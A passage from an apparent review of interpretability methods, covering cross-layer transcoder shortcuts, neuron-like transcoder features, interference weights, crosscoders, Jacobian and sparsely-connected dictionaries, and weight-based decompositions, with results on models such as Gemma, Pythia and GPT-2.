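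A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs producing i directly, with no connection from e, f, g or h. But the network itself no longer gives the correct answer if the second-layer neuron is removed or its input from the first layer is cut. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data did learn the second step, and its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

The penalty encourages the shortcut because it is smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when a separate feature writes to each. Suppose a feature with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. Concatenated, the vectors have length √2 ≈ 1.41. Using a separate feature for each vector gives a total length of 2. Over 16 layers, the comparison is 4 against 16. The tanh further reduces the penalty for additional length, and CLTs that keep only the k most active features don't penalize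 it at all. Shortcuts may need a larger dictionary, but the penalty applies only to active features.

A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for much of what a language model does. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoder features built up steadily with depth. But a CLT that works as intended would also rely more on early layers, because it should represent a persistent feature only once, in the layer where it first appears.

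Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the memorised word "sell". Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model appears to use general grammar here. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph had no matching features and suggested pure memorisation. The researchers didn't know the true circuit, so they couldn't rule out that the CLT was right.

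Commenters disagreed about how much the toy result matters. One wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs outside its training set, such as values between −1 and 1, and cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every number and still be different methods. Another commenter noted that one layer is enough to compute this function and asked whether skipping a step was then a fault. The researchers answered that a CLT should show how the original network solved the problem. A third commenter had already tried the proposed remedy, penalizing each layer's decoder separately, on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This is some evidence that the original penalty is not the main cause in real models, though it is only one informal trial.

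Given the toy network result, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in a CLT graph of the Dallas prompt could be a real shortcut or two steps that the CLT has merged. To tell which, researchers would have to block the "Texas" step in the original model and check whether "Austin" still appears.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

The Boolean network concerns CLTs, but per-layer transcoders may not follow the MLP closely either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) examined 13 open per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output weights, respectively, of a single neuron. These features are rare in early layers but often account for around half of all feature activations in late ones. In the Gemma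 3 family, the late-layer share rises from 58% in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model.

The neuron features also seem to be the part of the transcoder that follows the MLP's computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. A faithful transcoder can score below 1, because superposition adds many small slopes that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore, but 0.05 is very low.

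Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. With 256,000 features, 12,600 of the 20,400 features that appeared in both transcoders matched neurons. With a million, 10,500 of 22,000 did, slightly under half. They concluded from these matches that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but "only" is too strong, because many of the recurring features did not match neurons.

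Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than a version of the MLP that kept only its most active neurons. With an added linear map, the reduced MLP preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but the researchers had trained the map partly on that measure. Transcoders were also far better at isolating specific two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski were unsure how far, if at all, the original model represents such features.

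## Finding a small set of connections that holds on every input

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas virtual weights are the same on every prompt. A short list of the weights that matter would therefore come close to the decompiled network Sharkey wanted. Such a list is hard to make because almost every pair of features has a virtual weight, and many of the large ones serve no purpose.

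### Interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces the problem to superposition. When features share dimensions, the connections between them must too. In the smallest case, a two-dimensional residual stream holds three features at 120° to each other, and a layer only has to copy each feature to a successor with the same direction. Three connections would describe this layer, but the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so there are nine virtual weights, three of 1 and six interference weights of −0.5. When only one feature is active, the interference weights do no harm, because the successors' ReLUs block negative inputs. When two are active together, each of their successors receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1.

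Deleting the smallest weights would solve this case, but not a more realistic one. When Olah and colleagues trained a toy model to represent a circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interfering weights overlapped in size. They suspect that safety research can mostly ignore interference, since the model would do better without this noise, but are not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

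Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight does little damage because other paths outweigh it. To find more cases, they scored each weight by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The "utions" weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and removing it lowers the loss.

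A filter that needs less computation keeps only the weights between features that are often active together. This removes a lot of interference, but it also removes inhibition, where one feature matters because it keeps another off. For example, a feature in the one-layer model fires on line breaks inside repetitive code. Attention gives it about as much input on other whitespace tokens, but strong negative weights from those tokens stop it from firing fully there. These negative weights are among the feature's most helpful, and a co-activation filter would tend to discard them because they work by preventing co-activation.

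Even a good filter leaves too many virtual weights. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 85% and raise the loss by less than 0.1 nats (the unit of the loss), but that leaves about 50 million. From a random sample, they estimated that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters. They doubt that a better score would help much, and suggest looking for different features instead.

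Four methods train the features with their connections in mind.

| Method | What training encourages | Same connections on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoders | One feature shared by several layers | They do not learn connections |
| Jacobian SAEs | Few strong influences across an MLP on each token | No |
| Sparsely-connected CLTs | Few virtual weights switched on | Yes, apart from changes in attention |
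| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Features that predict the next layer's features | Yes, but the weak ones remain |

### Sharing features across layers

Separate SAEs for each layer, like per-layer transcoders, can learn a new copy of the same feature in every layer. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 partly to avoid this. A crosscoder reads the activations x_ℓ of several layers and rebuilds all of them from one list of features z:

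z = S(ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓᵀ x_ℓ + b)),  x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

E_ℓ and D_ℓ are the encoder and decoder for layer ℓ, and S keeps only the most active features.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found that, in effect, only one or two layers drive each feature in crosscoders that cover eight layers. They set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the relative change in each feature's activation, then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. A feature that depends equally on all eight layers scores 8, and one that depends on a single layer scores 1. The average was about 2. The same calculation on decoder lengths gave over 7, because a crosscoder feature usually has decoder vectors of similar length in every layer, which makes it look as if it spans them all.

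This score shows where the crosscoder reads a feature, which may not be the only place the feature exists. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so the crosscoder may need to read only one of them.

To make features depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues built every feature's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers. They also hid each layer's input from the encoder 5% of the time, so that a feature relying on one layer would sometimes fail. Together, these changes roughly doubled the score and cut the squared reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 3,319 of the 16,384 features to be semantic concepts, up from 405. However, features that depend on more layers are not always better. With the shared patterns alone, the score stayed near 2, but the features classified text better (an average F1 score of 81.9, against 73.0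 with hiding added).

Even an ideal crosscoder would remove only the connections that carry a feature forward. It would not show how the network computes a new feature from earlier ones.

### Penalising influence across an MLP

Farnik and colleagues worked on that computation directly. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input x and another on its output y, with a penalty on every entry J_ij of the Jacobian between them (the slope of output feature i as input feature j changes):

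loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

where k is the number of active features in each SAE. The full Jacobians for one training batch would have about a trillion entries. But with k = 32, only the 1,024 entries between active features can be nonzero on any token, and three matrix multiplications are enough to compute them. On Pythia-70M, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the cost of training two.

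On Pythia-410M, setting λ to about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser and only slightly worsened the reconstructions and the model's predictions. The features scored about as well as ordinary SAE features on automated interpretability tests. In smaller Pythia models, raising λ above 1 worsened every quality measure. Nearly all the damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues did not explain why.

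A network could lower this penalty by shrinking every slope equally, without becoming any sparser. The researchers checked for this by comparing measures that count all entries with measures dominated by the largest ones. The measures that count all entries fell much more, so most of the effect was real sparsity. The researchers also tried the method on transformers with random weights. Their Jacobians were less sparse to begin with, and the penalty increased their sparsity less, which suggests that the method detects structure learned in training.

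Slopes can still miss a connection that depends on a threshold. In most of the pairs that failed the linearity test, the slope was close to zero, but lowering the input feature typically switched the output feature off. A larger limitation is that the strong connections can differ from token to token. A few strong connections per token could add up to a very long list over a whole dataset, and the weak connections never reach exactly zero. The method also covers only one MLP at a time.

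### Learning which connections to keep

In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Jacob Drori (2025) made the list itself the thing to learn. Every virtual weight V_ij gets a switch M_ij, which is either 0 or 1 and stays the same on all inputs. Leaving out biases and attention, the activation of feature i is

a_i = φ(Σ_j M_ij V_ij a_j)

Training penalises the number of switches that are on. A negative weight can keep its switch, so the method can represent inhibition.

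Drori trained CLTs for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs of Pythia-70M, and ran them twice at every training step. In the first pass, each dictionary takes the original model's activations as input. In the second, each feature receives input only from earlier features whose switches are on, plus the activations that enter the first layer. As in an attribution graph, the attention patterns and normalisation factors come from the original model. The loss combines the reconstruction errors of both passes, a penalty for disagreement between them, and the penalty on switches.

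The second pass would train poorly on its own, because errors in early layers would corrupt the input to every later layer. It might also reach the right activations through steps the network doesn't use. The first pass is meant to keep the features close to the original computation, though CLTs can also take shortcuts.

Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, but it stayed poor. Even with every switch on, the second pass did worse than ordinary dictionaries, because it drops whatever each dictionary fails to reconstruct and the errors accumulate. Many features also "died", meaning they did not activate on any of about a million test tokens. Ordinary dictionaries had a similar number of dead features in the same training setup, so sparse connections are not the main cause. However, more features died in the second pass than in the first.

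One feature fires on capitalised words after "of", as in "University of Oxford". It should need little more than one earlier feature for "of", but it has 169 incoming connections, most of which seem to come from features that fire on "of" in different contexts. This is feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among many narrow features. Ordinary sparsity training encourages it because one narrow feature can replace both a general "of" feature and a separate context feature. The later feature doesn't depend on the context, so it has to connect to every narrow "of" feature.

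Adding the general feature back can make the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose a network uses "elephant" for some computations and "animal" for others. If the "elephant" feature already includes the information that elephants are animals, activating "animal" as well adds that information twice. Drori suggests Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, but notes an argument by the researcher Lucius Bushnaq that this conflict may be inherent to SAEs. People can also group split features by hand, as Anthropic does in its attribution graphs.

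The number of switches is another obstacle because it grows with the square of the number of features. A CLT the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, with 30 million features, would need hundreds of trillions of switches. Drori proposed using co-activation to choose about 1,000 candidates per feature before learning the switches, but that could discard inhibitory connections before training. Drori also doubted that the learned connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but had not compared the two.

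### Training features to predict the next layer

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, did not limit the number of connections. They trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's. A module encodes the residual stream into 32 active features and decodes them into a prediction of the stream one layer later. The next layer's encoder then turns that prediction into features ẑ, and training compares them with the features z that the same encoder finds in the real stream:

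loss = ‖ẑ − z‖²

They trained the modules from the last layer backwards, freezing each one before training the one below it. The module at the last layer learns to match the model's output probabilities.

The concentration of connections between adjacent layers was measured by the share of each feature's total absolute virtual weight that goes to its five strongest targets. On GPT-2 Large, this share was 23.1% for SAEs, 34.4% for CLTs and 54.5% for the new method. The new method's remaining 45.5% is spread over about 20,000 features.

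The measure partly restates the training objective, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge. Training rewards decoder directions that activate the right few features in the next encoder, and the measure is high when decoder directions line up with only a few features in that encoder. They also ran a control experiment, which showed that concentrated weights are easy to produce and are weak evidence on their own. They trained an unrestricted matrix to map one layer's features straight to the next layer's. Averaged over eight models, its top-five share was 0.766, compared with 0.537 for their own method. But the matrix explained only 31% of the variance when predicting the next layer's encoder outputs from the current layer's, both taken before selection of the top 32. Assuming that the residual stream stayed the same explained 32%, and their method explained 59%.

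The intervention results are more independent. Kaneko and colleagues changed feature activations to make the models' text more positive or negative and their answers more truthful, adjusting each method's strength so that all shifted the output probabilities equally. Their features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 the effect was significantly larger than with any of the seven alternatives. On GPT-2 Large, their features moved the probability of positive sentiment by an average of 0.197, compared with 0.178 for the next best method, crosscoders. Removing their most active features also disrupted the output more than removing those of SAEs trained end to end (0.216 against 0.185, averaged over the eight models).

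These experiments show that the features matter to the output, but they don't test individual connections. Many of the strongest connections also seem to link a feature to its continuation in a later layer. In one chain, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" had clear successors from layer 14 to layer 17. A language model compared 50 features with their strongest targets and labeled 72% of the pairs as the same concept. Each module also takes input from only one token position, so it can only estimate what attention will bring in from other positions. The matrices that Riggs and colleagues fitted across attention have the same limitation.

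### Looking for sparsity in the weights

Other researchers have stopped trying to connect dictionary features and instead work with the weights. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch with most of their weights held at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. However, this method explains a new model instead of an existing one, and such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Small circuits can be misleading here too. Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Drori found that the circuits could be readable and still unfaithful to the model's computation.

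Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices with few nonzero entries:

hW ≈ Σ_i (h · A_i) B_i

Each unit i reads a few coordinates of the input h through the column A_i and writes to a few output coordinates through the row B_i. Fitting the matrices took less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed for the same loss. At that loss, the circuits typically needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reproduce a task, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. However, the units connect to the model's own coordinates, and the residual stream's coordinates are close to arbitrary. The connections are the same for every input, but finding the units that matter still requires choosing a task.

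Sharkey has since turned to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components are trained to be simple, and so that only a few are needed on any one input. Researchers have used this method to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy task, and have extended it to small language models, including GPT-2.

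Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that this should avoid feature splitting and work equally well on attention and MLPs. The argument about splitting relies on a rule that removing any combination of unneeded components must not change the output. Suppose a decomposition lists one mechanism w twice, once for elephants and once for cats, and adds a third component −w so that the sum is still w. On an elephant, the first copy alone gives the right answer, so the other two components are unneeded. But removing only −w leaves 2w, which gives the wrong answer, so the rule forbids the duplicate.

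The approach gives up the ready-made features of a dictionary and has to estimate which components each input needs. It can also be hard to fit. Yan and colleagues tried a 2026 version on single matrices and had to change its objective because the original form did not match the model closely enough for their circuit comparison.

The assumption that mechanisms add up may also be wrong. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network stores two features as the positive and negative sides of one dimension, and both need to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but two separate doubling mechanisms would add up to a weight of 4. A decomposition could treat the shared weight as one component, but that becomes less natural when mechanisms share only some of their weights. Interference also remains. Components in different layers still communicate through the residual stream, and Turner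 and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to contain the same kind of noise.
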